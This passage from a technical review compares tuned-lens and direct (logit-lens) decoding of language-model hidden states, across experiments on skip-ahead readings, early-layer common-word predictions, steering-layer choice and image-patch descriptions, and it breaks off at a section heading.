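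A common word at the top of a reading may therefore mean that the layer predicts a common word, or only that the lens has little information to use. Experiments between October 2025 and March 2026 tried to find out which is true of early layers. Direct decoding does not fall back on common words. On an unreadable layer it often gives nonsense, which warns the reader that something is wrong, whereas a tuned lens gives sensible, frequent words.

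### Reading Italy as Rome

In the two-city example, the translator made a layer's prediction look uncertain. A translator can also make a layer look closer to the final answer than it is, as the matrix in the first section did by turning countries into capitals.

Suppose a model is prompted for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands. Its vocabulary has four words, each with its own entry in the hidden state, and we ignore normalisation. By a middle layer, the model has computed only the country, so the hidden state there has a 4 for "Italy" and zeros elsewhere. Later layers convert the country into its capital.

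Direct decoding gives "Italy" a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%. A translator could add Italy's entry to Rome's and France's entry to Paris's, then set both country entries to zero.

| Word | Hidden state | Direct decoding | With the translator | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| France | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Rome | 0 | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
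| Paris | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The layer holds only the intermediate concept, "Italy". Reading it correctly gives a KL divergence of 5.37 bits from the model's output, while wrongly reading the eventual answer, "Rome", gives zero. Training on the final distribution would therefore make the lens skip ahead, showing "Rome" instead of "Italy" at this layer.

The intervention tests of 2023 would not detect this distortion. If we remove the Italy direction by setting its entry to its average, say zero, the translator's reading drops from 95% "Rome" to 25% for each word. The model's later layers no longer have a country to convert, so the output loses "Rome" as well. Removing the direction strongly affects both the lens's reading and the model's output, which is the pattern Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 410M and took as evidence of faithfulness.

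Stimulus-response alignment, which compares the changes word by word, can reward the error. Suppose we replace Italy with France in the hidden state. The translator's reading and the model's output both change from "Rome" to "Paris", so the translator's alignment is 1. The direct reading changes from "Italy" to "France", but the probabilities of those two words in the output do not change. By the formula that Belrose and colleagues used, its alignment is exactly 0, even though it shows what the layer holds.

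Both tests compare the lens with the model's output, as the training loss does, so neither can show whether the layer holds a country or a capital. We would expect the tuned lens's higher alignment in Pythia 160M whether its translators corrected representational drift or skipped ahead to the results of later layers. Researchers did not try to distinguish these explanations by measurement until 2026.

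### Whether one matrix could do this

The example assumes that a matrix can turn countries into capitals in a real model. Hernandez and colleagues found that this is possible for some kinds of fact. For each relation, such as "the capital of" or "plays the instrument", they built an affine map from the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Italy") to the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer ("Rome").

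They computed these maps from the model's derivatives instead of training them. For each of eight examples of a relation, they calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the subject's hidden state changes the final hidden state. They averaged the eight Jacobians and scaled up the result by a constant because it underestimated the real changes.

For countries and capitals, the map's top word matched GPT-J's for 84% to 87% of new countries, depending on the prompt's wording, though the dataset has only 24 countries. Running the map backwards gave a change to the hidden state that should produce a different capital. With that change, GPT-J gave the intended capital 92% to 94% of the time, so the model uses the same directions as the map.

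Other relations were much less linear. Of the 47 that Hernandez and colleagues tried, 48% had a map that worked for most subjects. For company chief executives, none of the linear methods they compared matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. The method also did poorly on the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it. For the sports that athletes play, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. If translators do skip ahead, they probably do so only for some facts, and mostly in the middle of the model.

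Later work supports the general finding. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between forms of a word, the matrix works nearly as well without its added constant. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) is closer to the tuned lens, because its maps go from the subject's hidden state to the answer's vector in the output step. It scores them by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right answer ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on. On subjects left out of training, the best layers averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

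One gap between these results and the tuned lens is the position being read. Hernandez and colleagues read the hidden state at the subject, where the next word is usually something like "is", so there is no reason to expect a tuned lens to show "Rome" there. The Italy example requires the country to be present at the last position of the prompt.

The other gap is that they used a separate map for each relation, while a tuned lens has a single translator per layer for all text. Yet a single affine map can handle several relations if the layer also records what the question asks for. Suppose it holds both "Italy" and "a capital is wanted". The map adds 4 to the score of every word connected with Italy, and 4 to the score of every capital:

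- Rome gets 8, because it fits both.
- Italy and Paris get 4 each.
- France gets 0.

Softmax turns this into 96% for "Rome". If the layer records that the answer should be a country, the same map can add the second 4 to "Italy" and "France" instead, and "Italy" gets 96%. This works because adding scores multiplies odds, so a word that meets both conditions becomes much more likely than words that meet only one. A real translator would have to fit thousands of such associations into one matrix, and how many it learns from ordinary text has to be measured.

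Hernandez and colleagues also used their maps as an "attribute lens", and the results show how much a reading can depend on the choice of map. They applied the lens to GPT-J's hidden states for the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley is a former US senator who played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. From the same hidden states, the map for sports produced high-scoring guesses about his sport, and the map for universities produced guesses about where he studied.

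In another test, they misled GPT-J with prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. It was useful because its matrix extracted something other than the model's next-word prediction, which is all a tuned lens's matrix is trained to extract.

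### What a lens cannot supply

A lens computes its reading from h alone, so by the data-processing inequality the reading cannot contain more information about the model's answer than h does. In the two-city example, no translator could have shown "Lima" for one text and "Nairobi" for the other, however long it was trained. When a tuned lens shows "Rome" on prompts about Italy and "Paris" on prompts about France, the layer must contain something that distinguishes the two cases, which may be the capital, the country or even the name of the landmark.

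It can also be harder than in the toy example to tell whether a translator is reading a capital or computing it. Hernandez and colleagues describe the early layers as adding facts about a subject to its hidden state. If those layers have already written "Rome" into the hidden state for Italy, in a direction of its own, a translator that shows "Rome" is only reading it. A linear map from the hidden state to the capital exists whether or not the layers have done this, so finding one doesn't show whether the translator is reading the capital or computing it.

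For some questions, though, an affine map cannot do the remaining work. Suppose a model has to say whether two landmarks are in the same country, and a layer holds both countries but has not compared them. Let f be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". In an affine map the contributions of the two countries simply add up, so

f(Italy, Italy) + f(France, France) = f(Italy, France) + f(France, Italy)

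To answer correctly, the map would need both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. Leaving aside the small nonlinearity of normalisation, if a tuned lens gets all four combinations right, the model must already have computed the comparison by that layer. The objection is therefore strongest for facts that a model looks up, such as capitals, and weaker for answers that depend on how two pieces of information combine.

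### A study that chose direct decoding

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether multilingual models work in English internally when the input and output are in other languages. To do this, they had to choose between the two lenses. They studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" used the logit lens because a tuned lens would "optimize away" the signal being studied. A tuned lens is trained to map internal states to the final, non-English prediction, even when those states correspond to English. The English word corresponds to the intermediate concept in the Italy example, and the Chinese word corresponds to the answer.

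In one of their tasks, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They used words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could follow the probability of "flower" and of its Chinese equivalent, 花, at each layer.

In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then fell as the Chinese word's slowly grew, and the Chinese word was the more probable of the two in roughly the last five layers. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes, which had 32, 40 and 80 layers. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

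Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state lies along the directions that the unembedding scores as words. In the largest model this share stayed at around 20% through the layers where English dominated, and rose to 30% only when Chinese replaced it. They infer that the middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not that the model translates into English and back. Direct decoding can only output words, so such a concept appears as "flower". Taking that word literally would also mislead a reader, though in a different way from a lens that showed the later Chinese output, 花, at these layers.

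Wendler and colleagues base their case against the tuned lens on its training objective rather than on a measurement. They predict that the lens would hide the English signal in the middle layers, but this depends on what else those layers hold. If a middle layer contained the concept of a flower but nothing usable about the target language, the lens's best reading would be the average of the model's final predictions over all texts that produce such a state. If the lens's training text were mostly English, this average would still favour "flower". The English signal would disappear only if an affine map could also read the target language from the layer. Wendler and colleagues believe that the middle layers do carry this information, which makes their prediction plausible.

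Later multilingual studies, such as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), have also used the logit lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) checked the lens's readings against activation patching, which copies hidden states from one prompt's run into another's to see when the output changes. When the target language was Norwegian, the logit lens gave common English function words a total probability of 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.97 by layer 33. The patching results mostly showed the same order, with English and other Latin-alphabet text emerging at layer 16 and Cyrillic and Chinese only at layer 24. At least in this model, the English phase that Wendler and colleagues wanted to preserve does not appear to be an artefact of direct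 decoding.

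## October 2025 to March 2026: do early layers really guess common words?

In the early layers of several language models, the tuned lens mostly shows words such as "the". In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues argue that this reflects how the models work. In their account, a model starts with a statistical guess, a word that is common in any text, and later layers refine the guess using context. nostalgebraist had speculated about something similar in *interpreting GPT*, but hadn't measured how often it happens. Gupta and colleagues measured it and tested whether the lens could be creating the pattern.

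### What the lens shows at the first layers

They used the published tuned lenses for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ranked each model's tokens by how often they occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23% to 25% of that text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35% to 40%. They then cut Wikipedia paragraphs off at random points, ran the beginnings through each model and recorded the lens's top prediction at every layer.

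In Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top word at the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens for more than 75% of the texts, while the model's final top word was one of them for only 33%. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 57% and 30%, and the other two models showed a similar trend.

In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, about 80% of the common words read at the first layer had changed to other words by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues see this as evidence that the early words are provisional guesses.

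But a lens that ignored the hidden state and showed "the" for every text would produce a similar replacement rate. Pythia's final top word is one of the ten common tokens 33% of the time, so it is "the" at most 33% of the time, and the lens's reading would differ from it at least 67% of the time. If "the" made up a third of the common-token cases, the rate would be 89%. A replacement rate of 80% therefore can't show that the model held a guess and then revised it.

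The results for rarer words are more puzzling, because when the first-layer reading was a token outside the hundred most frequent, the final output was almost always a different token. Even a lens that used only the current word should do better, since "Angeles" is a safe prediction after "Los". The rare words read at the first layer may mostly be decoding errors, which would mean that the lens extracts little from that layer.

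Direct decoding with the logit lens gave the opposite result, with most top words in the early layers coming from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early layers. The size of the vocabulary supports their explanation, because a lens that picked at random from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would land outside the top thousand 98% of the time. The logit lens result is therefore not evidence that early layers predict rare words, but it doesn't support the claim that they guess common ones either.

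### Matching the average probabilities

If the tuned lens unfairly favoured common words, it might give them more probability than the model does. To check, Gupta and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, at each layer and in the final output, and plotted the results for four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final output, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens does not add probability to common words.

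This is the same as the test for marginal bias, and the training loss that Belrose and colleagues chose pushes a tuned lens to pass it regardless of what the layers contain.

The averages are also a poor guide to which word ranks first. Suppose a lens returns the model's average distribution for every text, with "the" at 5% and every other word below that. This lens has no marginal bias, but its top word is always "the". The model itself might rank "the" first in only 8% of texts, because it gives the word a high probability in some contexts and almost none in others.

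The count of top words therefore depends on how well the lens distinguishes one context from another. Common words can make up most of the top predictions at the first layer even though the lens, on average, gives them no more probability than the model does.

### Why the pattern appears only in early layers

Gupta and colleagues also point out that each layer's translator is trained separately with the same loss. They argue that if the loss created a preference for common words, the preference would appear at every layer, but it fades with depth.

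This argument works against a fixed preference for common words, but not against a fallback that depends on how much information the translator can use. The best reading is an average over the contexts that the lens cannot tell apart, so it changes as the layers provide more evidence. In the previous section's example, "the" stayed ahead of "Lima" by 5 to 1 although the layer's evidence favoured "Lima" by a factor of 100. If a later layer provides a factor of 10,000, "Lima" leads by 20 to 1. Common words dominate only the early reading, even though the loss is the same in both cases.

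Gupta and colleagues expect real guesses in the early layers because little context has reached a position by then, and the middle layers, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge, have not yet run. With so little information, the best guess is a common word. They write that this strategy of guessing common words "naturally emerges" from the pressures of pretraining.

However, pretraining scores only the final output, so the first layer can store the current word and gather context without predicting the next one. The tuned lens has its own loss at every layer, which trains it to make the best possible guess from limited information. Small updates that each lower the final loss could still lead the model to form early guesses, but the argument about the best strategy applies more to the lens than to the layer.

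### Retraining the lens with less weight on "the"

Common words contribute more to the KL loss, so Gupta and colleagues worried that a translator might learn to decode them well and rare words badly. In their most direct experiment, they retrained the lens in two versions, one with the usual loss and one with the contribution of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000.

They chose this factor to make "the" count about as much as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000, but it made "the" count for less than that. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the corpus, so a thousandth of its share is about 0.0045%, whereas the 900 tokens in that group average about 0.02% each.

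The plotted results are for Pythia-6.9B. In its early layers, "the" was the second most frequent top word both before and after the change. Tokens that actually rank between 101 and 1,000 appeared much less often. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers themselves contain the preference for common words.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the reduced weight did. The paper describes the change both as masking the token's contribution to the loss and as updating the translator less often for that token, which are two different procedures.

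One procedure would multiply the term for "the" in the KL sum by 0.001 at every position. The best reading then gives each word a probability proportional to its weight times its average in the model's output. For "the", with an average of 5%, this is

(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.0053%

A fully trained lens of this kind should almost never show "the". If Gupta and colleagues trained their lens this way, it is surprising that "the" still appears, and it may mean that the translator did not learn the best reading.

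The other procedure would skip nearly all the positions where "the" is the word to be predicted. But the lens trains on whole distributions, and the model also gives "the" some probability at positions where another word comes next. Suppose "the" comes next at 5% of positions, and the model gives it 40% on average at those positions and 5% on average overall. Without those positions, its average is

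(0.05 − 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.95 = 3.2%

This is still enough to make "the" one of the most probable words when the lens has little information to predict from. The lens would be trained on far fewer examples where "the" is correct, but its target would still favour the word.

Under this second procedure, the experiment counts against the explanation Gupta and colleagues had in mind, that "the" dominates because the translator is trained on it so often. It does not count against the fallback, which comes from the average output and not from the number of updates. They also reduced the weight of only one of the ten tokens in the top group.

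Those nine tokens may have kept "the" near the top. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in a model's unembedding space approximately encodes the frequencies of all words. They found it without running any text through the model, by fitting a vector d so that its scores under W_U match the logarithms of the word frequencies. This worked for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. A translator can learn to favour "and" and "of" by moving its output along this direction, and the frozen unembedding will then raise "the" as well. Cutting the weight of all ten tokens, or of the whole frequency direction, would be a harder test.

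### Do models fall back on word frequencies at all?

Liu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that something like a statistical guess exists inside these models. They split the normalised final hidden state into a part along the frequency direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The model's output is then approximately

p(word | context) ∝ f(word)^λ × L(word)

where f is the word's frequency in the training text, L depends on the remainder, and λ measures how far the hidden state extends along the frequency direction. If "the" is 500 times as frequent as "Lima", then λ = 1 multiplies its odds by 500, λ = 0.5 multiplies them by about 22, and λ = 0 leaves them alone.

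They measured λ over 200 Wikipedia passages. It was high at the start of each passage and fell as the context built up. When they shuffled the tokens in a passage, λ stayed high throughout, so the amount of text alone did not lower it. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. The frequency component also affects what models write. Reducing it to 65% of its normal size in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct cut errors on a set of school mathematics problems by 14.3%, while equally large changes along a random direction only made the model worse. In a wider test of nine models, the best setting reduced errors in all of them, but the reduction was significant in only two.

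So models do fall back on word frequencies when the context gives little information about the next word. But Liu and colleagues define λ only for the final hidden state, after all the layers have run. A model may add the frequency component late, once it has computed how much the context narrows down the next word. Gupta and colleagues' logit lens results suggest that early hidden states do not point strongly along the frequency direction. If they did, the logit lens would show common words. The early layers could still encode a guess of common words along another direction, or the translator could add that guess.

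Averaging lens readings cannot show whether a guess that is the same in every context comes from the layer or from the lens. If every hidden state at a layer contains the same constant vector, the translator's matrix turns it into another constant vector, which affects the reading in the same way as a change in the translator's own vector b_l.

### When particular kinds of word appear

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to measure how early different kinds of words become the top prediction. For each text, they took the model's final top word and found the first layer at which the lens ranked it first. Determiners such as "the" reached first place at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at about layer 20.

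A lens that shows "the" by default would produce this difference even if the model took equally long on every word, because the default is right from the start whenever the answer is "the". As a check, Gupta and colleagues instead recorded the last layer at which the ranking changes. This doesn't solve the problem, because a correct default never has to change.

Gupta and colleagues recognised that frequency could explain the result, so they turned to factual questions, whose answers are rarely common words. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. They infer that choosing the answer takes more computation than completing it.

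This is better evidence because a preference for common words cannot produce it, though a related shortcut could. Once the model has written "New York", the current word alone makes "City" likely, and a translator can learn that association without the layer having predicted anything. The late appearance of the first token is harder to dismiss, and shows at least that an affine map can't read the answer from the earlier layers.

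### Patching between two tasks

Gupta and colleagues also tested one of their claims on the model itself. They argue that when a question has a fixed set of answers, the model first gathers the valid options and later chooses among them. They tested this on SST, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions with the answers A to D. They used the lens to define a transition layer, the first layer at which the valid options take the top two places for SST or the top four for MMLU.

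They then used activation patching, copying hidden states from a run on SST into a run on MMLU. If the model has gathered its options by a given layer, the state copied from that layer should carry the sentiment labels into the MMLU run. In three of the four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B), the transition layer found with the lens agreed well with the layer where patching's effect on the model's behaviour changed.

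The two did not match in Llama 3 8B. On the sentiment task, the lens ranked "neutral" beside "positive", although "neutral" was not an option. On MMLU, it promoted three of the four answer letters, sometimes with a lowercase letter in the remaining place. Under the strict definition, the transition therefore comes late or not at all. Gupta and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to these near misses. Applying a looser definition, fixed in advance, to all four models would show whether the lens's timing was otherwise right.

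The agreement supports using the lens to tell when answer options become available in the middle of a model. It isn't evidence about common words at the first layer, where the options haven't yet appeared in either task.

### What the current word alone can predict

The claim that early layers guess common words can mean two things. It may mean that an early layer holds a guess of "the", which later layers use and revise. Or it may mean only that "the" is the best prediction an outside observer could make from what an affine map can read at that layer. To tell these apart, researchers first need to know what a lens would show if the layers had done no computation.

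Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, came close to such a control. A bigram prediction uses only the current word to predict the next one. They fitted a linear map from a model's input embeddings, before any layer has run, to hidden states that the unembedding turns into bigram predictions. They compared these predictions with true bigram statistics by correlating the surprisal (the negative log-probability) that each gives to the actual next words.

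| Model | Embedding and unembedding only | With a fitted linear map between them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 |

In two of the three models, a single matrix could turn the current word's embedding into reasonable next-word predictions that no layer had made. Chang and Bergen conclude that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe, with many false positives, while the logit lens is too weak and misses predictions that exist. They fitted their matrix by regression to the outputs of a cut-down model, so it was not itself a tuned lens, but a tuned lens translator has the same kind of matrix and could learn the same associations.

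Their other experiments give the guessing account some support without using a lens. They searched for small sets of weights that make bigram predictions when all the other weights outside the embeddings and normalisation are zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough for a correlation of 0.959, and the largest share of them was in the first layer's feedforward network. Removing these weights from the full model made its predictions much worse, and its text just repeated a single frequent word. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

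Chang and Bergen also measured how much rotation it takes to map each layer's hidden states to the input embeddings and to the final hidden states. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The first layer appears to start turning the current word into something closer to a next-word prediction. They don't claim that the model makes bigram predictions there. If it does, "the" would appear after "of" because "the" often follows "of", which is a more specific guess than picking a word that is common overall.

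### Controls that would decide the matter

The simplest missing comparison is with a table that gives, for each current word, the model's average final distribution after that word. Researchers could count how often the table's top entry is one of the ten common tokens, and how often it matches the tuned lens's top token at the first layer. If the table reproduced both the 75% share in Pythia-6.9B and most individual readings, there would be no need to suppose that the first layer guesses anything. Training a tuned lens directly on the input embeddings would test nearly the same thing with the usual software.

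A lens trained on shuffled targets would give the lower limit. The target for each hidden state would be the final distribution from a randomly chosen position, so the lens could do no better than predict the model's average output everywhere. Balcells and colleagues used such a control in their experiments with letter sequences. On Qwen 3.5 9B, their lenses trained on shuffled or random targets stayed far from the true probabilities at every layer. So their lens needed real targets to succeed, but this control alone can't show which part of a successful reading the layer had already computed.

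Together, these baselines would measure how much a layer adds. Suppose the average divergence from the model's output is 5.0 bits for the shuffled lens, 3.6 bits for the current-word table and 3.5 bits for the first-layer lens. The current word would then account for 1.4 of the 1.5 bits that the lens gains, and the first layer would have added only 0.1 bits of readable context. If the lens instead reached 2.5 bits, the layer would have added 1.1 bits.

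A comparison with a randomly initialised model would test what training contributes to the layers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state using a few features from a large set, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then used a standard score to measure how well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. They fell to about chance only when random noise replaced the word embeddings.

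Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in trained models became less tied to single tokens with depth. Random layers evidently preserve the identity of the current word. The most useful version of this control for the tuned lens would keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything between them and the unembedding, as one of their variants did. The translators would have to be trained to match the trained model's output, because a random model's own output would not be expected to favour common words. If translators trained this way also ranked common words highest, the pattern would not depend on anything the trained layers compute.

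All of these controls measure what a lens can read. A layer could pass them all by making context easier to extract, even if it held no guess that the model uses. To test for such a guess, researchers would have to change it. They could find the direction that makes the first-layer lens favour "the" over "and", reverse that preference in the hidden state, and see whether the final output shifts the same way in contexts where either word could come next. They would also need to check that the change had not just replaced the current word with another, since "of" and "salt" are followed by different words whether or not the first layer predicts them.

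## February to September 2026: tuned and direct decoding compared on new tasks

Most earlier tests of the tuned lens compared its readings with the model's output, which the lens is trained to match. In 2026 several researchers used lenses for tasks where success is measured differently, such as choosing where to intervene in a model or describing part of an image. On these tasks the tuned lens often did no better than direct decoding, and sometimes did much worse.

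### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. The same vector may work well at one layer and do nothing at another, and researchers usually find a good layer by trial and error. Billa tested whether they could use a lens instead. He used five families of prompts, including arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") and geography ("Paris is the capital of").

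For each family he picked a target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and computed a steering vector at every layer l:

d_l = average hidden state on prompts with the target answer − average hidden state on the other prompts

He then added d_l to the hidden states on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. The best layer is the one with the largest rise. Each lens's choice is the layer where its top word was most often the correct answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose 26 layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25.

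| Family | Best layer | Direct decoding's choice | Share of the best effect | Tuned lens's choice | Share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

Direct decoding led to the best layer in three families and to one almost as good in a fourth. The tuned lens led to the best layer only in geography.

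Billa's explanation is that direct decoding uses the same unembedding, W_U, through which steering affects the output. The steering vector d_l stays in the residual stream until the output step. Ignoring normalisation, it changes the logits by d_l W_U, so it raises the target's score directly only if it points along a direction that W_U associates with the target. Direct decoding applies W_U to the hidden state, so it gives correct answers mainly at layers where the answers already lie along such directions. The tuned lens first multiplies the hidden state by A_l, which can turn a direction that has no effect on the logits into the one for the right answer. The model never applies A_l, so steering along the original direction would not directly raise the target's score.

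This leaves out the later layers, which also respond to the steering vector. If they converted it into the answer as the translator does, steering at the layer the tuned lens chose would work well. In the analogy family, steering at that layer, layer 21, had only 8% of the best effect, so a successful reading of the layer was a poor guide to the effect of changing it. A probe trained on labels was an even poorer guide. It distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first. In the sequence family, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall.

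The comparison is less one-sided than it looks in the table. Direct decoding failed only on geography, where it chose the last layer, and when Billa excluded that layer it found the best one there too. The tuned lens's worst choice, for arithmetic, was also the last layer, so the same exclusion might have helped it. The steering vectors for analogies and word transformations are also unreliable, because only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the target answer. Always steering at layer 24, which requires no lens, gave between 79% and 100% of the best effect in every family. Steering on these tasks works late in the model, so a lens built to give good readings earlier is likely to choose layers that are too early.

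### A repair at the last layer

On Qwen 1.5B, direct decoding after the last layer gave the right answer to 0.2% of the geography prompts, an anomaly that Billa attributes to a mismatch in normalisation. The tuned lens raised this to 57.6%.

The drop at the last layer is strange because direct decoding there is the model's own output step, so its accuracy should equal the model's. On Gemma 2 2B, where the tuned lens did not remove the drop, direct decoding got 28.0% of the geography prompts right at the last layer, while the model got 60.1%. The drop may come from how the experiment extracted the hidden states. Some widely used software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, and a lens that normalises it again would read a distorted vector. A translator could learn to undo much of that distortion. If this is what happened, the repair is useful in practice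 but is little evidence of how Qwen encodes its answers.

A gain in Gemma's middle layers is easier to attribute to the lens. At layer 22, tuning raised accuracy on geography from 26.0% to 69.8%. Across model families, correct answers appeared two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens. Billa recommends it for studying when a concept first emerges, though a translator that anticipates the results of later layers would make the concept appear to emerge too early.

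To look for information that neither lens could read, Billa trained a small neural network on the correct answers. It could complete most sequences from layer 1, whereas direct decoding didn't reach 10% accuracy until layer 19. He takes the part of this gap that remains after tuning as evidence that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly. But the network scored 100% on geography, where the model itself scored 60.1%, so the network may have learned some of the answers from its labels, as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned random tags.

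### Describing patches of an image

Language models can also process images. A vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small connecting network converts these vectors into inputs that take the place of words. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether lenses could show what the language model represents at the image positions.

They combined three language models with three vision encoders and trained only the connecting network to produce captions. They then decoded the hidden states at patch positions and asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words described the patch, something it suggests, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5's judgments matched human ones in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

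Krojer and colleagues tested the tuned lens on the three combinations of language model and encoder where direct decoding had done worst and the one where it had done best. Averaged over layers, tuning raised the share of patches with a related word by 1.8 percentage points for LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP and lowered it for the other three. On the best combination, OLMo-7B with CLIP, tuning raised the share in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

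The training target may be the problem. Krojer and colleagues trained the translators only on image positions, to match the language model's final distribution there. But the loss used to train the connecting network covers only the words of the caption, so that training doesn't reward the model for a sensible output at a patch, where the next input is usually another patch. Suppose a patch shows a clock, the hidden state at layer 24 resembles the one for "clock", and the final distribution favours a line break. A perfect tuned lens would show the line break, and the judge would mark it as a failure.

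Poor training is the other possible cause. The lenses were trained on about 1.15 million image positions, a fifty-seventh of the tokens in Belrose and colleagues' recipe. However, each translator started as the identity, so too little training should have left its readings close to direct decoding. A drop of more than 30 points means training moved the translators a long way, either towards an unhelpful target or because the optimisation was unstable. The KL divergence on new images would help distinguish these two explanations. If it fell while the judge's scores also fell, the lens learned its target well, but the target was wrong for the task.

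The patches hold content that neither lens shows. Krojer and colleagues' own method, LatentLens, compares the hidden state at a patch with stored hidden states for words in about three million image descriptions and returns the closest matches. On the same four combinations, it found related words for 62% to 77% of patches. The image descriptions give LatentLens an advantage, since their words are likely to suit some part of a picture. But chance can't explain most of the matches, because LatentLens found related words for only 12% of patches when the connecting network had been trained for just 100 steps.

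*What do your logits know?* took a different approach to lenses for models that process images. It trained the lenses on ordinary text from the Pile, then studied the models on questions such as whether a picture contained a grey sphere. At the position where a model is about to answer such a question, its final distribution is a real prediction, so a lens trained to match it has a sensible target.

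### Comparing open models with closed ones

Researchers can't inspect the hidden states of most commercial models, so they study open models and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested this hope on yes-or-no reading questions. It recorded each model's log-odds (the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false"), then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. The models were more similar in their answers than in which sentences affected those answers. For a typical pair of models, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other.

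To find out where this agreement arises, the researchers applied direct decoding to every layer of five open models. The effects of deletions hardly correlated between models in the first half of the layers. The correlation then rose sharply, and by the last layer one model's effects accounted for about 40% of the variation in another's.

They repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 new prompts and saw no sign that the choice of lens mattered much. This exploratory check used one training run and only some of the layers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

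The method of comparison also hides one of the two corrections that the tuned lens makes. Let v be the unembedding column for "true" minus the column for "false". Ignoring normalisation, the lens reads the log-odds as v·(A_l h + b_l). If deleting a sentence changes h to h′, the reading changes by

v·(A_l h + b_l) − v·(A_l h′ + b_l) = v·A_l(h − h′)

and the constant vector b_l drops out. It makes no difference to the correlation of the log-odds themselves either, because adding the same number to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. A direct lens that gave "true" far too little probability on every prompt would therefore do as well as a corrected one. Only the matrix can make a difference, and only through its effect on the contrast between two words.

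The same cancellation occurs in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores attention heads by how much they add to the answer's logit. Its tuned version multiplies each head's contribution by A_l before the unembedding. The paper warns that some heads score low with either lens because their output points to the answer only after a later feedforward network has processed it. A translator that had learned to imitate the feedforward network might raise these heads' scores, but the scores would then include the network's contribution as well as the heads' own.

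### Finding an unspoken middle step

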